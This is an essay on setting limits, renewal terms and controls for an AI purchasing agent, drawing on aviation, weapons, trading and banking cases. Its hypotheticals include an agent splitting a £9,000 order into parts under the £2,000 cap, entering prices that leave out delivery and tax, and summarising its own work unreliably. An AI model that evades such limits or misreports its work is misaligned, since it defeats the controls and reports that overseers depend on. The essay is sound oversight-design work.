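Even an enforced boundary can be too close to something that needs protection. European aviation regulators address this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for drone flights too risky for the basic rules. Under version 2.5, published in 2024, the operator plans the flight as a set of nested spaces.

Suppose a firm wants to inspect a bridge with a drone flying no higher than 100 metres. The space in which it plans to fly is called the flight geography. Around this is a contingency volume, which in this case reaches up to 120 metres. A drone that strays into it must follow a recovery procedure, such as turning back or landing. Together the two spaces make up the operational volume. If the drone leaves the operational volume, the operator treats the flight as out of control and takes emergency measures, such as cutting the motors.

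The operator also keeps a buffer on the ground around the operational volume, in case the drone falls just outside it. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's flying height, which is 120 metres here. The adjacent area starts beyond the buffer and extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. At 20 metres a second, the drone would cover 3.6 km, so the 5 km minimum applies. The more people there are in the adjacent area, the more reliable the means of keeping the drone out must be.

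A purchasing mandate could use similar layers for quantities. If a ward normally orders 40 boxes of gloves, the agent might have to recheck the stock count before ordering 41 to 60 boxes, and be unable to order more than 60. Suppliers could agree to hold each order for an hour before dispatch, which would serve as the outer buffer by giving staff time to cancel.

A buffer like a drone's contingency volume doesn't work for limits on the kind of goods an agent may buy. A drone has to cross that volume before it reaches the school next door, but an agent can go from buying gloves to buying a scanner in one step, with nothing in between to trigger a recovery.

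### Time and area limits on weapons

The US military has to write a scope for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get new input from the operator. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security think tank, points out that the 2012 version limited only the time. The revision added the area, but it also replaced a duty to "ensure" these results with the weaker requirement of "sufficient confidence".

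The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgement covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon may then operate by itself, without a human approving each shot. Much of the human judgement therefore goes into setting the scope.

The directive also covers new versions of an automated system, a question the Lloyd's binder left open. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt. A modified version must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The hospital could similarly require a new decision on scope when its supplier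 replaces the language model, or when the agent moves from storerooms to operating theatres.

This wording may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a revision that would speed up deployment, shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

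The ICRC proposes a treaty whose limits wouldn't depend on what a commander intends. It would restrict the types of target and the duration, geographic area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, and allow its use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require human supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The treaty would ban weapons designed to target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. A commander who intends a month-long patrol of an entire coastline could satisfy the directive's test on time and area, but the treaty would set its own limits on both. States have not agreed to such a treaty, although a separate ICRC statement notes that a group of government experts has also recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

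The ICRC argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The user therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike that could happen within the area and period of use would be lawful. That is feasible only if tight constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The head of procurement can apply the same test to a purchasing mandate, where far less is at stake. If the mandate limits the agent to 300 product codes and 12 suppliers and sets a ceiling on prices, one person could take an afternoon to look through everything the agent might order, but nobody could do that if the mandate covers "whatever the wards need".

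### What software permissions leave out

Yossif found that OAuth scopes omit the price and counterparty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get authority, points out that a scope such as "files.read" also omits the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipient and an expiry when the task is done.

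Two such scopes can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. The hospital's agent needs to read stock spreadsheets and email suppliers. With "files.read" and "email.send", it could also read a file of staff salaries and email it to a supplier, and both actions would pass their separate permission checks.

Surapani and colleagues propose that each task carry an "authorization envelope", a structured record of the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may delegate the work. For a glove order, the envelope might let the agent read one stock file and write to one supplier's order desk until the order is confirmed. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can already carry such structured details. In their view, there is still no widely adopted vocabulary for stating the purpose a human has approved in a form that the system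 receiving the request can enforce. They also warn that an agent's powers can grow without anyone editing its permissions, for instance when somebody connects a new tool, and they recommend fresh approval when that happens.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that anyone can list all the operations an agent might need. They would instead limit the resources it can reach, reusing the access rules an organisation already has. For example, an employee's assistant might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. They treat delegation as a contract with constraints, which might let an agent read a mailbox only from inside the company network. Their proofs and benchmarks concern whether software can apply such rules correctly and quickly, not whether people will write good rules.

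Whether it works better to list permitted actions or limit resources depends on the job. A purchasing agent does a few things repeatedly, so the hospital can list them. A general office assistant may do something new every day, so limiting its files and accounts is more realistic. But limits on resources don't control what the agent uses them for. It opens the same stock file whether it is reordering gloves or telling one supplier what another charges. Restricting who the agent can send information to would help, although a permitted supplier could still receive information it shouldn't have.

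### Words that stop fitting the facts

A scope in ordinary language can also become ambiguous after everyone has agreed on it. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lets it attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, even within the area the commander set. The phrase was clear enough when the commander approved the attack, but its clarity depended on the tanks staying together.

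The hospital's "12 suppliers on the approved list" has the same weakness. One of them might open its website to outside sellers, or a larger company might buy it and move production to another factory. Orders would still go to a name on the list, but the hospital may have approved that supplier because it had inspected the old factory. The mandate could identify each supplier by its company registration number, exclude outside sellers, and suspend any supplier whose ownership changes until procurement has reviewed it.

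No drafter will foresee every change of this kind. The hospital can find some of the gaps with little effort by giving several experienced buyers the draft and 20 invented orders, and asking each buyer separately which orders the draft allows. If they disagree about an order, the hospital can reword the scope or require the agent to ask.

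## Setting limits on single actions and on the total

Even a well-written scope doesn't limit how much the agent may do within it. Suppose one of the hospital's 12 suppliers sells a portable ultrasound machine for £9,000. The £2,000 cap on each order should keep the agent from buying it. But the supplier also sells the main unit, screen, probe, battery and stand separately for £1,800 each, and the hospital has bought all five before as spares. The agent can therefore buy the whole machine by reordering each part. Each order is under the cap, and the five together fit within the monthly limit of £20,000.

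If the purchasing system rejects an agent's £9,000 order for a machine that a ward has requested, splitting it into smaller orders is an obvious next step, and the agent doesn't have to be devious to try it. Human buyers split orders too. UK procurement law generally makes public bodies add together contracts that they could reasonably have awarded as one, so that they can't stay below a threshold by dividing the work.

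### Five kinds of limit

A cap on each order doesn't limit the number of orders. If a faulty agent places *r* orders an hour, each worth up to *L*, and nobody notices for *T* hours, it can spend up to *r* × *L* × *T*. A cumulative limit *C* stops the spending at *C* even if nobody notices. If the hospital's agent is limited to three orders an hour of up to £2,000 each, a fault that lasts two hours could cost the hospital £12,000. Without the hourly limit, an agent in a loop could reach the £20,000 cumulative limit in under a minute.

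Limits on size, rate and running total deal with different failures. It is also useful to have a concentration limit, which caps how much of the total goes to one supplier or product, and a limit on actions the agent takes that nobody can undo.

| Limit | Example for the hospital | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | £2,000 an order | A mistyped quantity | Split orders and loops |
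| Rate | Three orders an hour | A loop, while there is still money left | Slow overspending |
| Running total | £20,000 in any 30 days | Overspending by any route | A bad purchase that fits within the total |
| Concentration | £6,000 a month with one supplier | Dependence on one firm | A purchase spread over several firms |
| Irreversible acts | £1,000 a month in orders that nobody can cancel or return | Mistakes that staff discover after delivery | Reversible mistakes that nobody discovers |

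The concentration limit would interrupt the ultrasound purchase, but only at the fourth order, after the hospital had bought three-fifths of the machine. It would be better for the purchasing system to link every order to the ward request behind it and apply the £2,000 cap to the whole request. The system would then refuse the second £1,800 order. Grouping orders by supplier would be cruder, since it would also block unrelated orders, such as a ward's gloves on Monday and gowns on Thursday.

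The running total depends on when the count starts and what goes into it. If the hospital's "month" is a calendar month, the agent could spend £40,000 over 31 January and 1 February, which a rolling 30-day window would prevent. The system also has to count an order when the agent places it. If it counted only paid invoices, and suppliers invoiced after three weeks, the agent could spend the month's budget many times over before the total rose.

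### Controls on automated share trading

A fund that tried to buy a million shares all at once would push up the price, so stockbrokers' software routinely splits such a "parent" order into many small "child" orders. Regulators have had to work out whether a limit should apply to the parent order or to each child order.

Under the US Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with the wrong price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule contains no figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers can't adjust them. It must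 review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. A firm must count every order towards these limits as soon as it sends the order. It must also count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a firm lets clients trade through its connection, only the firm may set or change their limits. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* adds a second layer by requiring exchanges to block orders of unusual price or size as well.

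After a trading error at Citigroup set off a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how firms applied these controls. The resulting non-binding guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), deals directly with order splitting. Supervisors expect a firm to apply its limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check that the child orders together don't exceed the parent, in case the algorithm gets into a loop.

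ESMA also distinguishes a hard block, which the trader can't override, from a soft block, a warning at a lower threshold that the trader may dismiss. A limit that the trading desk can lift is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders may not get round a hard block by splitting the order it stopped into smaller ones. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set hard blocks together, with risk and compliance involved in any change. At the hospital, the ward that wants the goods would likewise have a say in the £2,000 figure but couldn't change it alone.

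These rules have not ended the failures. In November, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Britain's regulator had found lapses at wholesale banks that led to unintended trading positions.

### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, its router had once used code called Power Peg. This code used a counter to add up the shares bought for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power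 Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the switch that had turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that reached that server activated Power Peg, which no longer had a check to stop it. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, owed about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have, and lost over $460 million.

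Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the router. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's final positions, counting both those bought and those sold, were more than 3,000 times that limit. The limit had no effect because Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen didn't show the limits, so viewers had to remember them. It also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

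The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, and the firm's own review had concluded that its controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. An automatic firm-wide cap would have cut off the orders while engineers looked for the cause, although it would not have prevented the mistake and would have had to be high for a broker of Knight's size. Instead, the engineers worked on the live system and made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

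### MCAS: a limit that started again

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing limited each activation to 2.5 degrees of tail movement, up from 0.6 degrees in an earlier design. But if a pilot used the electric trim switches to raise the nose, MCAS reset, and five seconds after the pilot released them it could move the tail by the full amount again. The tail could tilt only about 5 degrees in that direction, so two full activations with a brief correction between them could bring it close to the end of its travel.

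On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, activated more than 20 times. For several minutes the captain reversed almost all of each movement, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The uncorrected movements added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, MCAS also activated repeatedly on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

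Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would promptly counter an unwanted activation. The crash had other causes, including that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that nobody had told the crew it existed, so a better limit is only part of the remedy. The redesign that the US aviation regulator approved in 2020 compares two sensors and lets MCAS activate only once for each steep climb it detects. It also keeps the tail within a range where pilots can control the plane by pulling back on the column, so it limits the tail's position as well as each movement.

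A purchasing system can contain the same mistake. Suppose staff cancel a wrong £1,800 order and the system returns the money to the agent's budget. The shelf is still empty, so the agent orders the same goods again. However often this happens, the running total never rises. The hospital could still return the money but count cancellations separately, and suspend the agent after the third one for the same product.

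### JPMorgan: limits that were breached, raised and remeasured

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012, its London traders increased the net face value of a portfolio of credit derivatives, which pay out depending on whether companies default, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio that year. The office had limits or warning levels on five measures of risk, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the traders exceeded all five. They did so more than 330 times from January to April.

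One limit capped how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of insuring against default rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded it on 6 January and was more than 1,000% over by mid-April. Written guidelines required the office to reduce its exposure immediately after a breach. A trader instead asked for a higher limit, arguing that he needed it to shrink the portfolio. The bank didn't grant the increase or make the traders sell anything, and it replaced the limit in May.

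The bank took a different approach to value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. When the portfolio broke the limits for both the office and the whole bank in January, managers temporarily raised the limit. Later that month, with the portfolio still in breach, the bank hurriedly adopted a new model that the office had developed. This halved measured risk overnight and ended the breach. Because the bank did not lower the limit to match, the change also made room for more trades. In May the bank withdrew the model after finding that it relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas.

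The office's head of quantitative analysis, Patrick Hagan, also proposed moving trades between two formulas to minimise the capital the bank had to hold. He called the division "a matter of labeling". The bank let him sort the existing trades this way once. The office could choose the most favourable category for each new trade, but could not move it afterwards.

JPMorgan said that part of the problem was a lack of the right limits. The office did lack concentration limits, which the bank's investment arm used for the same products. But the existing measures gave plenty of warning. In February, one of them indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the eventual figure, and staff dismissed it as "garbage". Knight's staff couldn't easily tell that they had passed a limit, whereas JPMorgan's traders, risk staff and managers were routinely told of breaches, as was the chief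 executive in one case. The bank's regulator also received reports of the breaches and asked no questions.

### Who counts, who changes the limit and who answers a breach

At Knight, the program that placed the orders was also supposed to count them, and one change to the code removed the only safeguard. The hospital should therefore keep the running total in the purchasing system, where the agent can't alter it. An AI agent is also unreliable at tracking its own spending, because it may lose count during a long task or run in two sessions that don't share records. The purchasing system should also set money aside before it releases an order. Otherwise two £1,800 orders sent at the same moment could both pass when only £2,000 is left. If the agent passes work to other agents, their orders have to count towards the same total.

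Preventing the agent from changing the limit is not enough if the agent supplies the figures checked against it. Suppose the £2,000 cap applies to the price the agent enters, and the agent leaves out delivery and tax. Or suppose urgent orders have a separate budget and the agent decides which orders are urgent. In both cases the agent can get around the limit without changing it, much as JPMorgan's traders did. The system should take prices from the supplier's quotation, and a member of staff should decide which orders are urgent. If the hospital later changes how it calculates the total, it can run the old and new methods side by side for a month and adjust the limit so that the change doesn't inadvertently allow more spending.

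Small increases in the limit also need monitoring. ESMA warns trading firms that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a manager raised the £2,000 cap by 10% every month, it would pass £6,200 within a year, even though each increase would seem too small to review.

JPMorgan's traders could not officially raise their own limits, but their managers and risk staff could, and the people who received the breach reports had no fixed task. The EU's rule on repeated trades is better in this respect, because the system stays off until a particular person acts. The hospital could lock the agent's ordering account after an attempted breach and name one person in procurement, with a deputy, who can unlock it after recording the cause. ESMA also expects firms to have written follow-up procedures and to keep statistics on how often each control is triggered.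 Those statistics would help the hospital distinguish a single unusual order from daily attempts to exceed the cap.

Locking the account is a heavy response to one order that is £50 over the limit. The hospital could refuse that order and lock the account only if the agent then tries to buy the same goods in smaller orders, or reaches the limit several times in a day.

### Harms without a unit

ESMA notes that some firms use generative AI and other advanced models to produce trading signals, which ordinary algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human in between. It tells firms to allow for this when they set their limits. The controls can still work because every order has a price and a quantity, however strange the model's reasoning. Many AI agents take actions that can't be reduced to such figures, such as sending emails and sharing files, and the harm these do has no obvious unit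 of measurement.

Suppose the hospital's agent can open patients' files to reorder fitted items such as leg braces. The hospital could cap it at 20 files a day. The cap is worth having because it would stop the agent from copying the entire database. But the number of files is a poor measure of harm, because sending one HIV test result to a patient's employer is worse than sending 20 shoe sizes to a brace maker. Files can also reveal more together than separately. A list of appointment dates and a list of postcodes may each be harmless alone but identify a patient when combined.

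Differential privacy provides a true running total for one kind of disclosure. An organisation adds random noise to each statistic it publishes about a group of people, and sets a limit, written *ε*, on how much each release can reveal about any one person. These limits add up, so two releases at 0.1 and 0.3 have a combined limit of at most 0.4, and the organisation can stop when it reaches a total fixed in advance. The US Census Bureau used such a total, called a privacy-loss budget, for the 2020 census. The method suits an agent that answers questions about averages. It does not work for an agent that has to send a named patient's measurements to a brace supplier, since noise would make the brace the wrong size.

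Misleading messages are even harder to control. A cap of 30 emails a day limits how far an error spreads, but one email telling a supplier that its gloves failed a safety test could end a contract. The mandate therefore has to rely mainly on controlling each message. For example, the agent might fill in fixed templates for routine orders and leave anything else as a draft for staff to send.

For messages of moderate importance, the hospital could limit how many the agent can have sent that no one has checked. With a limit of ten, the agent would stop after the tenth unchecked message until someone had checked some of them. The hospital would not have to put a price on the harm, and no more than ten mistaken messages could be waiting undiscovered, provided the person checking pays attention. The limit doesn't undo a harmful email already sent, so it is suitable only where a prompt correction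 would put things right.

### When tight limits push work into exceptions

Every limit described so far can be set too low. If a ward's normal fortnightly order costs £2,300, a £2,000 cap will stop it every time. Staff will then approve the excess without looking, split the order themselves, or buy the goods on a departmental card whose spending no system totals. Despite its strict mandate, the hospital would have less control over its spending than before.

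Knight's case suggests that exceptions deserve more attention than the ordinary route. The firm's price control would have refused some badly priced orders, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders behind the disaster were of that kind. JPMorgan's experience also supports the objection, since people who see a limit broken every day come to think the limit is wrong, sometimes correctly. The limit that the bank's portfolio exceeded from January to May relied on a measure that added up the risks of different products without allowing for how they moved together, and JPMorgan eventually decided the measure was not valid.

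This is a good reason to base limits on evidence. ESMA expects firms to use quantitative data, and the hospital has years of past orders. It could set the cap on each order so that only about one ordinary order in 50 exceeds it, and revise the figure if the agent reaches it much more often. It could also raise that cap to £2,500 and leave the monthly total at £20,000, which would remove most of the exceptions without increasing the most the hospital could lose in a month.

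There will still be some exceptions. Under the EU regulation, a firm may release an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The hospital could apply the same conditions to a £2,300 order, while still counting the £2,300 towards the month's £20,000. Otherwise, the easiest way to overspend would be to request many exceptions.

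## Setting the duration and the terms of renewal

The total the hospital's agent can spend depends on its monthly cap and the length of its mandate. The hospital chose 90 days, but it could as easily have chosen 30 or 365. A mandate that lasts too long is likely to become outdated. If it expires too often, the wards may find that nobody has renewed it, and whoever renews it may start doing so without reading it.

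### Four kinds of ending

A mandate's terms can set it to end on a fixed date, when the task is complete, when circumstances change, or when the delegate changes. The hospital's mandate uses only a fixed date, day 90, which has no particular connection to the hospital's needs.

Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF (2026) lists "intent-expiry" among the lessons the forum drew from talks with firms about AI agents. Under intent-expiry, an agent's authority ends once it has done what the user wanted. Its example is an agent that looks for a mortgage and stops when the user has secured one. The forum pairs this with prominent requests to renew consent while the agent is working. It presents both as patterns that help users keep control, and neither is a rule.

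In the mortgage example, the mandate could end when the lender makes an offer or when the purchase completes, which may be months later. If it ends at the offer, the buyer loses the agent's help with the remaining paperwork, but if it runs to completion, the agent keeps its access to the buyer's finances until then. A buyer who gives up looking for a house reaches neither point, so the mandate also needs a final date. At the hospital, restocking never finishes, so intent-expiry would suit only separate errands, such as equipping a new ward before it opens.

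In law, a change of circumstances can end authority without anyone deciding to end it. In England, an ordinary power of attorney lapses if the person who gave it loses mental capacity. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors went on defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had been certified insane. The Court of Appeal held that their authority had ended and made them pay the other side's costs. The hospital could likewise have the agent's authority over a product end automatically when the manufacturer recalls it, or its authority over a ward's orders end when the ward closes. But someone has to connect the recall notices and the list of open wards to the purchasing system, or the agent could go on ordering after its authority has ended.

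When the supplier installs a new language model, the hospital is delegating to a different agent. If the mandate names the model's version, the purchasing system can reject orders from any other version until staff have re-tested the agent. The hospital would need advance notice from the supplier, since AI companies retire old models and might do so before day 90. New instructions or tools can also change an agent's behaviour. The hospital might suspend the agent only for changes to its model, instructions or tools, and accept security fixes on notice, because suspending the agent for every fix would give the supplier a reason to delay them.

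### Repair deadlines and departure times in aviation

Airliners may fly with some equipment out of order. An airline's minimum equipment list, which its regulator approves, sets out what may be broken, under what conditions and for how long. Three standard categories allow 3, 10 or 120 days for the repair, counted from the day after the fault is logged, so an airline that logs a three-day fault on 3 March has until the end of 6 March to fix it. A fourth category has limits specific to each item. The aircraft can fly safely without the item but has less in reserve if something else fails, so the airline gets less time to repair more important items.

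Under European rules, an airline with an approved procedure may extend a standard repair period once, by no more than its original length. It may do so only when events beyond its control, such as a missing part, have prevented the repair, and it must notify the regulator. The hospital could also set different durations for parts of its mandate, such as a year for gloves it has bought for a decade and 30 days for a newly approved supplier.

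If a fault keeps disappearing and returning, a repair deadline that restarts with each report won't show how long the fault has lasted. In the year before AirAsia flight 8501 crashed in December 2014, the airline recorded 23 problems with the system that limits the movement of the aircraft's rudder. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, staff treated the problem as solved when the system passed a test after a reset, and the airline's analysis of its records didn't lead to a lasting repair. The fault came back four times on the last flight. The crew apparently tried to reset the computers by cutting their power, then lost control of the aircraft. Their handling of it also contributed to the crash, which killed all 162 people on board. Renewing a mandate can likewise hide how old its terms are, so a hospital that issues the same 90-day mandate every quarter should record when somebody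 last reviewed the terms as well as when somebody last signed them.

Air traffic controllers set short time limits on some departure clearances. At a US airport with no tower in operation, a pilot who will fly on instruments may receive a clearance that becomes void if the aircraft has not taken off by a stated time. Controllers keep other instrument traffic away from the airport while they wait, so an open-ended clearance would block that traffic for as long as the pilot delayed. A pilot who misses the time can't extend it and has to get a new clearance. The pilot must also tell the controllers, within 30 minutes at most, that the aircraft is still on the ground. Otherwise they treat it as overdue and start search and rescue.

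The hospital needs something like a void time for one-off approvals. If the head of procurement approves a substitute glove on day 40 because the usual one is out of stock, the agent shouldn't be able to use that approval on day 80. The approval could lapse after two days, and the agent could report whether it had placed the order.

### Completion times in nuclear plants

A US nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work and set a "completion time" for dealing with each kind of failure. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) traditional standard text for one common design, the operator has 72 hours to repair one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators. Within an hour, and every eight hours after that, it must check the plant's connections to the outside grid. If it misses the deadline, it must shut the reactor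 down within 6 hours and bring it to a cold, stable state within 36.

The deadline reflects the chance that the other generator will also fail when the plant needs it. Engineers originally set most of these deadlines by judgement. With the NRC's permission, some plants now calculate longer ones. They estimate how much the broken equipment raises the annual risk of damage to the reactor core, and set the deadline for when the added probability of damage reaches 1 in 100,000, up to a maximum of 30 days. If a failure raises the annual risk by 2 in 10,000, the limit is a twentieth of a year, or about 18 days. The plant must recalculate if something else breaks. The method also limits the added risk of a large release of radioactivity.

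Several short deadlines can add up to a very long one. Suppose pump X fails, and pump Y fails just before the deadline for repairing X. The operator repairs X on time, but it fails again just before the deadline for Y. If this pattern continues, the plant may never have both pumps working, even though every repair is on time. The NRC's standard text used to address this with an outer limit, which in its worked example was 10 days after the plant first fell short of the requirement. Many plants have since replaced that limit with their own administrative controls. The hospital could set a similar limit by letting the head of procurement renew the mandate three times, then requiring someone to write a new one from scratch.

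The NRC sometimes lets a plant run past a deadline when a forced shutdown would be riskier than a short wait. But money can influence such decisions. In 2001 the NRC wanted reactors at risk of cracks in the fittings on the reactor vessel's lid to complete inspections by 31 December. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had granted the extension largely to spare the company expense. An operator that wants more time should have to show that waiting is safe, and the cost of stopping should not count as evidence.

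### Ninety days for access to bank data

Open banking has produced the best evidence of what happens when authority given to software expires on a fixed schedule. It lets a customer give a budgeting app or accounting program access to a bank account. EU law requires strong customer authentication, typically a password plus a code or fingerprint, whenever a customer looks at an account online, even through an app. An app that updates overnight could not work under this rule, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) exempted access to balances and recent transactions, as long as the customer authenticated at the start and at least every 90 days.

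Banks didn't have to use the exemption, and some asked for authentication more often or on every visit. Each pairing of an app with a bank also had its own 90-day count, so a customer who used two apps with four banks had eight deadlines. Britain's FCA told firms that the repeated check was a way to make customers reconsider whether they still wanted to share their data, so the same procedure both proved identity and renewed consent.

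Many customers never completed the re-authentication required every 90 days. *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper from Open Banking, the body that then ran the UK's standards, describes one provider that lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days, a rate equal to about 43% in a year. FDATA's *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* gives a typical loss of 20–40% at day 90. FDATA, a trade body for the apps' providers, was arguing for a longer period, and customers also leave apps for other reasons. But at one provider in its response, 32.7% of users failed to renew, and more than half of those logged in again later, so they had apparently not decided to leave.

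The rule also led people to look for ways around it. In a survey cited by FDATA, about 77% of nearly 500 bookkeepers and accountants said they frequently had out-of-date records because a client had not renewed. Some clients suggested making the accountant a user of the bank account, so the accountant could renew for them. That would give the accountant more access than the program had, and the client would no longer be the one deciding whether to renew.

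The EU and the UK changed the rule in different ways. In its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), the EBA extended the period from 90 to 180 days and required banks to apply the exemption when customers use an app. Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days, while others asked for a year or more. The EBA said 180 days struck a good balance, but it didn't calculate the figure. It couldn't abolish renewal because the underlying directive requires authentication. A bank can still demand authentication early if it has documented reasons to suspect unauthorised access or fraud. The change took effect on 25 July 2023 (FIN, *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023*, 2022).

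The UK kept the 90-day interval but, from 26 March 2022, no longer required banks to re-authenticate customers who used an app, according to the law firm Linklaters. Instead, the app's provider has to ask customers every 90 days whether they still consent. FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave providers four months to start. The change separates consent from proof of identity and lets customers respond in the app they already use, but it also means that the firm asking for consent profits when customers give it. FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) acknowledges that the regulator had no data to estimate how many more customers would keep using their apps.

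The main lesson for the hospital is that a lapse often means nobody got round to renewing. The purchasing system could remind the head of procurement two weeks before day 90 and a deputy a week later. If the agent's supplier sent the reminders, it would have the same interest in securing a renewal as the makers of the budgeting apps.

The rules for payments by AI agents are not yet settled. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) asks whether the provisions on authentication and consent need to change for these payments. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (October 2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering delegated authority.

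### Renewals that nobody reads

A mandate can be renewed on time without being reviewed. Consent fatigue, which South describes and DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) also warns of, can affect renewals as much as purchases. Even a careful reviewer can misjudge a renewal if all the information comes from the party that wants it.

Under American surveillance law, for example, a court can authorise surveillance of a US citizen as a suspected foreign agent for 90 days at a time. The FBI obtained such an order against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, in October 2016, and the court renewed it three times. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, 10 of them new in the renewals. In January 2017 the FBI had interviewed the main informant behind some of the allegations, who contradicted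 parts of them. The FBI repeated the allegations in later applications without telling the court about the contradictions, so the judges were deciding on renewals using information that hadn't been properly updated.

The hospital should therefore not rely on the agent's summary of its own work. The head of procurement could look at stock that the wards threw away, orders that staff cancelled, and complaints from nurses. At renewal, the hospital could also remove any authority the agent hasn't used. If the agent placed no orders with three of the 12 suppliers, those three would come off the list unless someone gave a reason to keep them.

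### Calculating a renewal interval

The hospital can estimate a sensible renewal interval by comparing the value of the staff time spent on renewals with the losses from acting on a stale mandate. Suppose it renews the mandate every *T* days, and each renewal takes staff time worth *c*. Changes that make the mandate stale occur at random, *λ* times a day on average. After such a change, the hospital loses *h* a day until the reviewer corrects the mandate at the next renewal.

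The chance that the mandate is still up to date *t* days after a renewal is e^(−*λt*), so the chance that it is stale is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Averaging that over the *T* days and adding the cost of renewal gives the daily cost:

*c*/*T* + *h* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*)]

When *λT* is small, few intervals contain a change, and a change falls on average halfway through. The part in square brackets is then about *λT*/2. The daily cost becomes *c*/*T* + *hλT*/2, which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

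*T* ≈ √(2*c*/(*hλ*))

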